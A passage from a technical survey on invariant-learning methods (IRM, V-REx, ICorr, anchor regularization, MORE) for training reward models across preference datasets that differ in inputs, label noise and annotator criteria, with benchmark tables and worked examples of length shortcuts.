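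If only $\sigma_2^2$ varies between environments, the losses are equal only when $b=0$, and the model correctly gives no weight to $X_2$. If only $\sigma_Y^2$ varies, the losses are equal only when $b=1/v$. The loss is then lowest at $a=0$, so the model gives no weight to the cause and predicts only from the spurious variable. In one simulation with varying target noise, the squared error in the spurious variables' weights was 19.2 for risk extrapolation and 0.10 for IRM.

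This is a serious concern for preference data, where some sources have more careless annotators than others. V-REx could favor a spurious feature because that feature makes the losses more equal across sources. IRM does well in the simulation because the target is numerical, but it lacks that protection when the noise is in preference labels.

### DomainBed and well-tuned pooled training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined how useful such methods are in realistic settings. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing a model, which made their results hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model. They found that pooled training, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the best specialized methods on all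 the datasets. They also argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

*Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) describes the procedure in more detail. Every method starts from the same pretrained ResNet-50 image network and gets the same data augmentation, number of training steps and random search over hyperparameters. Each source domain contributes 80% of its images to training and 20% to validation. The paper also reports that the published code and seeds did not reproduce the published results, because the search drew different hyperparameters.

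V-REx was not among the original nine algorithms. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* later ran it on the four cheapest datasets, choosing settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| V-REx | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

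VLCS combines four photograph collections, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. No method consistently leads on these datasets. Pretraining seems to matter much more than the objective. In an earlier PACS experiment with AlexNet, an older network, the same paper reported 70.6% for pooled training and 71.1% for V-REx. Pooled training with ResNet-50 scored about 15 points higher, although other training details also changed.

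The Colored MNIST column shows how much the results depend on the rule for choosing a model. DomainBed holds out each environment in turn. When the reversed environment is in the training data, color matches the label about half the time overall, so pooled training learns shape and should score about 75%. When the reversed environment is held out, a model that follows color scores about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53%, close to what all three methods achieved, while a model that always used shape would average 75%. IRM and V-REx therefore seem to have lost their advantage when the reversed environment was held out, which is the only case where they needed it. This happens because the rule picks the model that is most accurate on held-out images from the 80% and 90% environments, where following color gives 85% accuracy and following shape, the invariant feature, gives 75%.

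DomainBed is six years old, but researchers working on IRM still treat its benchmark result as one to overcome. Yoshida and Slavakis cite it when they say that IRM variants often fail to beat well-tuned pooled training, and they respond by changing the penalty. IRMv1 averages the gradients in an environment and then squares the result, whereas their version squares each example's gradient before averaging. This makes the penalty linear in the data distribution, so they can extrapolate it beyond the training environments, as minimax REx does with losses. They report better accuracy and calibration than other IRM variants on four image datasets. If those variants lose to pooled training, however, outperforming them is only weak evidence for the new penalty.

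*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) argues that the usual ways of training and testing IRM can produce poor solutions and an incomplete picture of invariance. It recommends training with small batches and evaluating in several environments. It also introduces a variant, BLOC-IRM, and reports that it outperformed all the baselines across seven datasets.

Colored MNIST shows why several test environments are needed. In the reversed environment, a model that has learned to predict the opposite of what color indicates scores 90%, well above the invariant model's 75%, and would look like the best method. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* excluded runs with higher test than training accuracy from one of its comparisons because they had usually learned a rule like "not color". For reward models, the equivalent mistake would be to test only on a source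 where short answers usually win. Small batches also make each environment's loss and gradient noisier, which makes it more important to estimate the penalty from two independent halves of the batch.

### Planted shortcuts in text

Text classification is closer to reward modeling. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covers, and whether a film description belongs to a thriller or a romance. The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

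- **Label-generated:** They inserted a word that usually matched the label, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched in 70% of texts in one environment and 90% in the other.
- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection bias:** They inserted nothing but kept a biased sample of texts, with 70% and 90% following a chosen pattern. For news articles and film descriptions, the pattern was length. Most romances in the sample were long, for example, and most thrillers were short. For book reviews, it was the star rating.

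Every shortcut was reversed in the test data. Pooled training and IRMv1 both trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. This resembles training a reward head on a frozen language model. The table gives test accuracy for pooled training first, then for IRMv1.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
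| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The two length experiments are the most relevant to reward models. IRMv1 gained 8 points on news and 49 on films when length was misleading, but lost 4.5 and 7.8 points on data resembling the training set. On a mix of texts like the reversed test set and texts like the training data, IRMv1 would do better overall only if texts like the reversed test set made up more than 36% of the news articles, or 14% of the film descriptions. The total share of texts with misleading lengths would have to be even higher, because some of the training texts have them too.

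The researchers chose the penalty weight by accuracy on the reversed test data, which normally inflates a result, but the choice probably didn't change the outcome here. An appendix table compares four weights at four levels of label noise for each task and type of shortcut. For label-generated shortcuts and selection bias, IRMv1 beat pooled training at all four weights in 23 of 24 combinations, though the weights were all fairly large. The confounding results are less reliable because the same table shows pooled training ahead of IRMv1 in all 12 combinations, which contradicts the main results and the paper's own description of the table.

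In the one remaining exception, news articles with label-generated shortcuts and no label noise, pooled training reached 80.7% and IRMv1 reached between 67.7% and 80.9%, depending on the weight. With clean labels, an article's content is a strong enough cue for pooled training to learn it. The main label-generated experiment had 20% label noise, which weakened the real cue and made the shortcut more predictive by comparison. Preference labels are noisy too, so a reward model may learn shortcuts for the same reason, although the noise in these experiments was equal in both environments.

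The researchers also varied the gap between environments, a quantity they take from an earlier empirical study of IRM by Choe, Ham and Park (2020). With no gap, there was no difference between environments for IRMv1 to use, and it behaved like pooled training. It improved as the gap widened, and even a small gap helped. Small gaps are easy to measure with tens of thousands of training texts per environment, but some preference sources have only a few thousand pairs.

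Some of the paper's warnings about IRM matter more than others for preference data. If class proportions change between environments, the best prediction can change even though the link between text and class stays the same. Preference pairs avoid this because putting the two responses in random order makes the two labels equally common. But if a hidden factor, such as a dataset's instructions to annotators, affects the label more strongly in some environments than others, IRM has no stable relationship to learn.

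### Shortcuts that come with the data

Two further experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* used less artificial cues. In the first, a model had to tell apart two professions from short biographies. Gender matched the profession's majority gender in 99% of biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none of the test biographies. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43.4% with pooled training to 78.8% with IRMv1. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), where the text offers better clues. Although gender was a natural cue, the researchers set its strength by resampling and flipped 25% of the training labels to make it competitive as a predictor.

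The second experiment replaced actors' names in 5% of film reviews, usually putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. The test data contained three versions of each review, which were the original, one with the expected actor and one with the misleading actor. Overall accuracy was 73.9% with pooled training, 74.5% with a weak IRMv1 penalty and 70.4% with a strong one. With the strong penalty, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with the misleading actor but fell from 75.9% to 71.6% on the original reviews. The strong penalty also overcorrected, because putting Sandler in a positive review now made the model more likely to classify it correctly. The reward models that developers had corrected for verbosity showed a similar overcorrection, a bias against longer answers.

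These smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much invariant learning could improve a reward model. The names appeared in few reviews, the test data did not consist entirely of misleading examples, and the language model already associated the names with other things.

IRM has produced even weaker results with environments that nobody designed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* summarizes several earlier studies. Koh and colleagues (2021) included IRM in WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring differences between data sources, and found no consistent advantage over standard training. Dranker and colleagues (2021) tested it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were text genres, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. In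 *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to training language models and saw clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than across varied collections of text.

Dranker and colleagues' comparison is especially useful because it changed the environments while keeping the task the same. HH-RLHF's collection stages and SHP's subreddits resemble the genres in that comparison, since nobody designed them to differ mainly in one accidental cue. A researcher could create environments that do by sampling preference pairs so that the longer response wins 70% of the time in one group and 90% in the other. If IRM removed the length cue in these groups, it would show that the method can work on a reward model, but the original datasets might still not differ in the way IRM requires.

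## Evidence that preference datasets label by different rules

In the controlled tests, researchers chose how the environments would differ and usually kept label noise equal. Preference datasets differ in their inputs, label noise and the criteria annotators apply. The invariance assumption allows only differences in inputs, and audits of real datasets have so far had trouble distinguishing the three kinds of difference.

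### Inputs, noise and criteria

Write $\omega(y \succ y' \mid x)$ for a source's labeling rule, the probability that its annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ when they see both as responses to $x$. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimizing

$$\mathbb E_{\text{pairs}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\ \big\|\ \sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\big)\Big],$$

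where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted probability is from the annotators' probability. The average covers the pairs that the source happens to contain. Two sources can therefore differ in which pairs they contain or in $\omega$ itself.

A difference in inputs changes the pairs but not the rule annotators follow. If some reward model can reproduce $\omega$ exactly, it is optimal in every source and the IRM condition holds. Otherwise, the best approximation can differ between sources. According to Pukdee and colleagues, the Bradley–Terry model fits when the preferred and rejected responses are independent of each other given the prompt, but may not fit when someone wrote the preferred response by editing the rejected one. In their simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the model fitted and 6.6 when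 it did not.

Noise changes $\omega$ in a simple way. If annotators in source $e$ mark the wrong response in a share $f_e$ of pairs, then

$$\omega_e = f_e + (1-2f_e)\,\omega.$$

This pulls every probability towards 50% but doesn't change which response most people prefer, provided $f_e$ is below 50%. If carelessness were the only reason Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, and both groups were equally careless, each would have made the wrong choice in about 25% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, so the true rate of careless errors is probably lower.

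Judging the same pair of responses by different criteria can reverse which one is preferred. Reddit votes reflect what a forum's readers enjoy, whereas GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback's responses on four specified qualities. A refusal may be preferred in harmlessness data but rejected in helpfulness data.

| Difference | Effect on the labeling rule | IRM condition | Equal losses, as V-REx requires |
|---|---|---|---|
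| Inputs | None | Holds if the reward model can represent the rule | Fails if one source has closer pairs |
| Noise | Moves probabilities towards 50% | Fails | Fails |
| Criteria | Can reverse the preferred response | Fails for features whose importance changes | Usually fails |

### Accuracy lost between datasets

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, using three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several annotators per pair, PKU-SafeRLHF has comparisons between safer and less safe responses, and RAIL has scores for responses on several criteria for responsible AI. They mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from a smaller model's labels, but also trained large models on the original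 labels for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the Llama-3.1-8B models trained on the original labels, averaged over three runs.

| Test dataset | Mean length of preferred response (tokens) | Preferred response is longer | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 56 | 59% | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
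| HelpSteer3 | 389 | 56% | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 275 | 56% | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 38 | 43% | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 82 | 38% | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic), 96.5% (RAIL) |
| RAIL | 47 | 34% | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic), 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Across these models and a second set based on Qwen3-8B, training on a different dataset lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points: 8.4 for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

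PKU-SafeRLHF lowers the harmlessness average because models trained on either of the other datasets did better on it than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. The same happened with Qwen. Training on RAIL gave the best results on PKU-SafeRLHF, even though RAIL is the smallest of the six datasets, with 7,862 training pairs. Different labeling rules alone could not produce this result, because they should favor the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Accuracy on another dataset evidently also depends on how clean and easy each dataset is. Le and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of prompts, response styles and annotation policies, because all three change at once.

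In the weak-to-strong runs, the small Llama model that produced the labels disagreed with the original labels on 25% to 31% of test pairs in the three helpfulness datasets. Averaged over both model families and all six datasets, training the large model on such labels instead of the original ones lowered its score by only about 1 point on the same dataset and 1.2 points on others. Noisy labels apparently do little damage to rankings under ordinary training, even though unequal noise violates the assumption behind IRM. The runs are not a clean test of noise, though, because the small model supplied probabilities rather than hard choices, and its mistakes were not random.

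The length figures create a problem for using these datasets as environments. The longer response usually wins in helpfulness data and usually loses in harmlessness data, so an invariance penalty across all six datasets would easily detect length. But harmless responses may be short because many of them are refusals, in which case the penalty would be detecting a difference in criteria. Within helpfulness data, where the criteria are more alike, the longer response wins 56% to 59% of the time, so length looks nearly invariant. Separating those two figures by two standard errors takes about 2,200 pairs from each source, and the V-REx penalty on a length-only model would be tiny.

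### Coverage of the test data

Pukdee and colleagues held more of the setup fixed. They trained one linear reward head for each of four datasets, using 10,000 pairs per dataset and frozen representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested all four heads on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
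| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Connectivity measures whether the training pairs vary in all the ways that matter on the test data. For two candidate reward functions $f$ and $g$, consider the ratio of the average squared difference between their margins on training pairs to the variance of $f-g$ on test responses. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of $f$ and $g$. For a linear head, this is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. A value near zero means two reward functions can agree on almost every training pair and still disagree on the test data.

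Pukdee and colleagues attribute the weak results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to poor coverage of inputs, as both concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. The result for SHP supports this explanation. SHP came closest to UltraFeedback, even though the Reddit voters who labeled it have little in common with GPT-4, which labeled UltraFeedback. However, PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy, and four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. The margins are also hard to interpret, because a margin of 8.8 in the Bradley–Terry model means a probability above 99.9%, which is far more confidence than these accuracies justify.

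Another limitation of the study is that Pukdee and colleagues replaced the original test labels with the choices of another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Testing all four heads against the same labeling rule makes the comparison fairer, but the accuracies measure agreement with Skywork rather than with people or GPT-4. If Skywork shares a bias with the annotators of one dataset, the head trained on that dataset will score higher. The training labels still follow four different rules, so the experiment does not show how much of the 8-point gap between HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback comes from coverage and how much from labeling criteria.

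### What annotators reward

A more direct approach is to find which features predict the preferred response in each dataset. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's numerical representation into a limited number of features that people can interpret. The method separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If no pair contains a refusal, for example, the data cannot show how annotators feel about refusals. The method therefore distinguishes a difference in inputs from a difference in the labeling rule.

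In one study of seven datasets, a small number of features accounted for most of the preference signal that the study's method could predict. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same approach to six datasets and puts the number at 5 to 10 concepts per dataset. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots, tended to vote against refusals and often in favor of toxic content. The workers who labeled Anthropic's harmlessness data presumably leaned the other way, since their task was to identify the more harmful response. When the two groups disagree about a pair of responses, a reward model cannot match both preferences, and correcting for careless labeling would not resolve the disagreement.

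This kind of audit still shows only associations. If annotators in two datasets appear to give different weight to a feature such as formatting, their criteria may differ, or formatting may accompany better content in only one dataset. The audit alone is therefore not enough to determine whether an invariance method should remove the feature.

### A case where the real cue varies

An invariance penalty can remove the wrong cue when sources are labeled differently. Suppose sources C and D are the same size, and quality, the real reason for preference, agrees with the label in 75% of pairs in C and 90% in D. Length agrees with the label in 65% of pairs in both.

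A reward model that uses only quality, with margin $m$, has these losses:

$$L_C=\log(1+e^{-m})+0.25\,m,\qquad L_D=\log(1+e^{-m})+0.10\,m.$$

They differ by $0.15m$, so their variance is $(0.075m)^2$ and the V-REx objective is

$$\log(1+e^{-m})+0.175\,m+\beta\,(0.075\,m)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(-m)=0.175+0.01125\,\beta\,m.$$

Without a penalty, $m=\log(0.825/0.175)=1.55$. At $\beta=100$ the solution is $m=0.237$, where both sides equal 0.441. The length-only model has the same loss on both sources, so its best margin stays at $\log(0.65/0.35)=0.62$ for every $\beta$.

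| Reward model | Margin | Loss on C | Loss on D | Mean loss | Objective at $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, fitted to the pooled data | 1.55 | 0.580 | 0.347 | 0.464 | 1.816 |
| Quality, refitted under V-REx | 0.24 | 0.641 | 0.605 | 0.623 | 0.655 |
| Length only | 0.62 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

V-REx switches from quality to length at $\beta\approx81$, even though the refitted quality model has a lower loss on both sources. IRMv1 also wrongly switches to length, at a penalty weight of about 15, because no single margin fits quality in both sources.

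V-REx also goes wrong when the reward model can use both cues instead of choosing one. If the cues err independently, pooled training gives quality a weight of 1.55 and length a weight of 0.62, so the model follows quality whenever the two conflict. V-REx barely changes the weight on length but shrinks the weight on quality, which drops below that of length at $\beta\approx28$ and reaches 0.26 at $\beta=100$. Once the model follows length in these conflicts, its average accuracy falls from 82.5% to 65%. In the earlier example, where length varied and quality was stable, $\beta$ had to exceed about 24 for the model to follow quality. Setting $\beta=30$ would therefore fix that model but make this one follow length.

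Careless labeling alone would not create this pattern, because it weakens every cue. If annotators in C were like those in D except that they chose the wrong response in 18.75% of pairs, quality would agree with the label 75% of the time, but length only 59%. For length to reach 65% despite these errors, it must agree with the labels C would have had without them in 74% of pairs. Someone who knew the error rate could correct for it and find that quality agrees with the label 90% of the time in both sources, while length agrees 74% of the time in C and 65% in D, which correctly identifies length as the unstable cue.

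The same data fit equally well with another explanation, in which the annotators in C are just as careful as those in D but care less about quality. In that case there is no noise to correct, and agreement rates cannot distinguish the two explanations. The example also has some basis in real data. In Le and colleagues' helpfulness data, the share of pairs in which the longer response wins varies by only 3 points, while Llama's accuracy on its own dataset varies by almost 7.

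### Penalties meant for unequal reliability

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, propose an objective called ICorr for environments with unequal noise. It replaces the variance of the losses in V-REx with the variance of

$$\rho_e=\mathbb E_e\big[(f(x)-\mathbb E_e f(x))\,y\big],$$

the covariance between the prediction $f(x)$ and the label $y$. They have in mind noise that affects the inputs, such as snow covering part of a dog in a photograph. Such noise raises the loss of even the correct predictor, and by different amounts in different environments. It doesn't change $\rho_e$, because it is independent of the label.

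They tested this on the example from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, adding a different amount of random noise to the inputs in each environment. With an unlimited penalty, IRMv1 and V-REx ignored every cue and had a squared-error loss of 0.50, while ICorr reached 0.18, the same as the best invariant predictor. The results on Colored MNIST were less clear. With moderate noise in one training environment and a clean test set, average accuracy was 53.7% for ICorr, 43.2% for V-REx, 36.9% for IRMv1 and 35.4% for pooled training. With stronger noise, ICorr fell to 44.2%, worse than guessing.

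For preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry loss shows what ICorr would and would not correct. Put the two responses in random order, let $m$ be the reward of the first minus the reward of the second, and let $z$ be $+1$ if the first won and $-1$ otherwise. Then

$$-\log\sigma(zm)=\log\big(2\cosh(m/2)\big)-\tfrac12\,zm.$$

Only the last term depends on who won. V-REx compares both terms between sources, while ICorr compares only the average of $zm$. ICorr therefore ignores some differences in inputs but is still fully affected by differences in labels. In the example with sources C and D, the quality model's average of $zm$ is $0.5m$ in C and $0.8m$ in D. The variance is $(0.15m)^2$, four times the V-REx penalty, so ICorr would switch to length at a quarter of the weight V-REx needs. This does not contradict the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which assumes that label noise is equal and that the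 real features have the same distribution in every environment. Closer pairs in one source would violate the second assumption.

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained policies, rather than reward models, using training signals of unequal quality. Each task appeared in several forms. A program could reliably check some of them, such as multiple-choice questions, while others were open-ended and needed another language model as judge. They wanted the policy to behave the same way in every form.

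V-REx performs badly here because it is symmetric. With two contexts whose losses are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the gradient of its penalty is proportional to

$$(R_1-R_2)(\nabla R_1-\nabla R_2).$$

If the policy does better in context 1, a step that reduces this penalty improves performance in context 2 but worsens it in context 1. Wang and colleagues replace this penalty with anchor invariance regularization (AIR), which treats the loss on the reliable context as a constant, so the penalty can only change performance in the other contexts. The table shows the share of test tasks, similar to those in training, for which the policy answered every form correctly.

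| Method | Safety | Moral reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training (GRPO) | 71.2% | 34.3% | 64.6% |
| With V-REx | 35.4% | 7.2% | 60.7% |
| With AIR | 84.6% | 59.9% | 63.7% |

V-REx did little harm in mathematics, where a program can check most answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap in reliability, which fits the argument that unequal supervision causes the harm.

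For reward models, the anchor would be the source with the most trustworthy labels. If D is the anchor in the example above, the penalty's gradient is $2\beta(L_C-L_D)\nabla L_C$, which gives C more weight in training. The quality margin cannot fall below 1.10, the best value for C, so the collapse disappears. But giving one source more weight cannot remove a spurious cue that helps in both, such as length in the earlier example. The anchored penalty discourages such a cue only if the anchor has the higher loss, since the other source then gets a negative weight. To rely on this, someone would have to know in advance that the most reliable source is also the one where the spurious cue is weakest.

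### Remedies and their costs

One simple adjustment is to give each source its own temperature, a number that multiplies all its margins. A noisy source can then have smaller margins without any change to the rewards. But this makes IRMv1 useless, because once each source has its best scale, the penalty is zero for any reward model, including one that uses only length. Separate temperatures don't help V-REx either. In the example with C and D, the variance of the quality model's losses rises slightly, from 0.0135 to 0.0141. A calibration penalty such as CLOvE could still detect miscalibration, since one temperature cannot correct errors at every level of confidence.

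A temperature also only approximates label noise, because noise does not rescale every margin by the same factor. If annotators choose wrongly 10% of the time in one source and 25% in another, the best margins differ between the sources by a factor of 1.8 for a pair on which careful readers would split 90 to 10, and by 1.6 for a pair on which they would split 60 to 40. Replacing the predicted probability with $f_e+(1-2f_e)\sigma(m)$ corrects this exactly if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. Estimating the error rate $f_e$ requires several labels for the same pair, and even then disagreement over taste can be mistaken for carelessness.

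Separate reward heads on a shared language model can also handle different criteria, because each source gets its own feature weights. However, this drops IRM's central requirement that one head be optimal for all sources. A new source also has no head, so someone must choose one of the existing heads or average them, and that choice determines the ranking whenever the heads disagree.

*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) proposes requiring invariance only within groups of similar environments. In its example, $x_1$ always raises the target $y$, $x_2$ raises it in some environments and lowers it in others, and $x_3$ is an effect of $y$. IRM over all environments keeps only $x_1$. IRM within groups that share the same sign of $x_2$'s effect can use both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and still discard $x_3$.

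Without outside information, the computation needed to find the right groups grows exponentially with the number of environments. Eight datasets can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and into any number of groups in 4,140 ways. Each group also has fewer environments, so it can rule out fewer spurious directions. By the linear threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues, eight environments can rule out seven, but a group of four can rule out only three. Choraria and colleagues add that pooled training would probably beat both versions of IRM in the simple setting where the model has direct access to the causes.

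Preference datasets fall into two obvious groups, helpfulness and harmlessness. Within Le and colleagues' helpfulness group, the longer response wins almost equally often in every dataset. Grouping datasets with similar criteria can therefore leave too little variation in an accidental cue, such as length, to expose it.

Relabeling every pair by one rule removes differences in noise and criteria. It can be expensive, since UltraRM's mixture has almost 750,000 pairs, and it discards any legitimate disagreement between groups of people. Relabeling only the clearest conflicts costs less. Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples in the LMArena data and report a 37% gain in safety with no loss in general performance.

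If a new annotator relabeled all the data, the invariance assumption would hold, but there would be much less reason to use IRM. Pooled training could then find the correct predictor too, unless the sources cover different inputs or the model is too limited. Neither IRM nor pooled training would remove the new annotator's own biases.

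## Reward-learning experiments that use differences between sources

The most direct test of invariance methods would be to train a text reward model with IRMv1, V-REx, Fish or Fishr, using named preference datasets as environments, and compare it with one trained on the pooled data, testing both on a dataset that neither had seen. Limited searches found no such experiment with IRMv1 or V-REx and did not cover Fish or Fishr, so one may exist. Wang and colleagues discuss IRMv1 and V-REx as tools for preference-based training, but they trained policies in their experiments. Among methods for reward models, DIAL treats the response-generating policy as the environment, and the PRISM method and CausalRM are designed to suppress shortcuts.

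The closest evidence comes from experiments that either use several named sources without an invariance penalty or apply one to something other than a text reward model.

### Reweighting five preference sources

In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, WebGPT, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and OpenAssistant's OASST1. They resampled each source to about 40,000 pairs and drew 16 pairs from each for every batch.

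In the first experiment, a separate reward model was trained on each of the five sources and tested on all five. Training on one source could lower accuracy on the others. On harmlessness pairs, training on harmlessness data also shifted rewards in the opposite direction from training on any of the other four sources.

Their method, MORE, adjusts how much each source counts in every batch. Let $G_e$ be the gradient of source $e$'s loss with respect to the reward head. MORE chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as small as possible:

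$$\min_{\lambda}\Big\lVert\sum_e\lambda_eG_e\Big\rVert^2,\qquad \lambda_e\ge0,\quad \sum_e\lambda_e=1.$$

The method then updates the whole model using the weighted loss $\sum_e\lambda_eL_e$. If the gradients conflict, the weights make them partly cancel. Zeng and colleagues treat each reward as a part shared by all sources plus a source-specific drift, and they want the weights to limit the drift.

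If only the reward head learns, MORE stops training when the weighted sum of the sources' gradients is zero, even if the individual gradients are not. It therefore ends at a solution of pooled training in which some sources count more than others. IRMv1's invariance condition is different because it penalizes every source whose gradient with respect to the reward scale is nonzero. Reweighting sources as MORE does cannot remove a spurious cue that helps in every source.

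In the earlier example with sources A and B, where length is the spurious cue, the slopes of the length-only model's losses start at −0.4 and −0.3. A larger margin would lower both losses, and the smallest combination of the slopes puts all the weight on B. The margin grows to 1.39, where the slope on B is zero and training stops. The model still relies entirely on length, with a somewhat smaller margin than the 1.73 from pooled training.

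The rule can also favor noisy sources. When all rewards are equal, a source with random labels has an average gradient of zero, so giving it all the weight would make the combined gradient zero and stall training. Real preference data are less noisy, but early in training the rule may still favor the source with the least reliable labels.

The table compares MORE with three alternatives. For each test set, the single-source column uses the reward model trained on that source. The next column averages the rewards of those five models. Accuracies are means over the five test sets, recalculated from the individual results because a few of the published means don't match them. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, after sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence.

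| Base model | Single-source models | Average of their rewards | Pooled training | MORE | Calibration error, pooled → MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65.5% | 54.9% | 62.6% | 63.3% | 5.4 → 3.6 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 65.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.6 → 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.4% | 58.2% | 70.1% | 70.3% | 5.7 → 4.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 70.9% | 53.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% | 5.6 → 5.0 |

MORE's accuracy ranges from 0.6 points below that of pooled training to 0.7 points above it. These differences could easily be due to chance, because the test sets have about 900 to 2,400 pairs each, which gives every mean a standard error of roughly half a point. None of the results measures out-of-distribution accuracy, because all five test sets come from sources used in training.

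Pooled training does well once the model is large enough. With Llama-2-7B, it was 4.9 points more accurate on WebGPT than training on WebGPT alone, although it lost 2.1 points on harmlessness. Averaging the rewards of separate models worked badly at every model size. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to conflicting preferences, but the five models also gave rewards on very different scales, so the one with the largest rewards could dominate the average.

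MORE improved calibration at every model size. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to less extreme rewards, so a simpler alternative might be to train on pooled data and then rescale the margins with a single temperature. Their baselines don't include this method.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward models to improve Alpaca-7B, a language model tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca generated four responses to each prompt, and they fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 preferred the policy based on MORE in 44% to 45% of comparisons and the one based on pooled training in 32% to 34%, even though the two reward models were about equally accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. They credit the better calibration, but a better scale cannot explain the result, because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change which response scores highest. The reward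 models must have ranked Alpaca's responses differently in ways that the test pairs did not reveal. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that scores on reward model benchmarks may correlate weakly with improvements in the policy.

This setup would need few changes to become a direct test. The batches are already balanced, so a researcher could train on four sources with an IRMv1 or V-REx penalty and test on the fifth. However, four environments are few compared with what the linear theorems require, and 16 pairs per source would give a noisy estimate of the penalty.

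### Testing across sources but training on one

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, measured the out-of-distribution accuracy that the MORE experiments lack. They studied multimodal reward models, which score answers to questions about images, and used three datasets:

- **VLFeedback** has 79,258 training instructions with four responses each. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judged the responses.
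- **POVID** has 16,336 training instructions. Its creators made each rejected response by inserting false details into a standard answer.
- **RLHF-V** has 5,265 training instructions. People corrected the errors in a model's response, and the corrected version is the preferred one.

Li and colleagues assume that a single representation predicts the labels in all three datasets, because all three are meant to promote faithful and helpful answers. They trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it on all of them. The table gives the accuracy of standard training with InternVL2-8B, a model that handles text and images.

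| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
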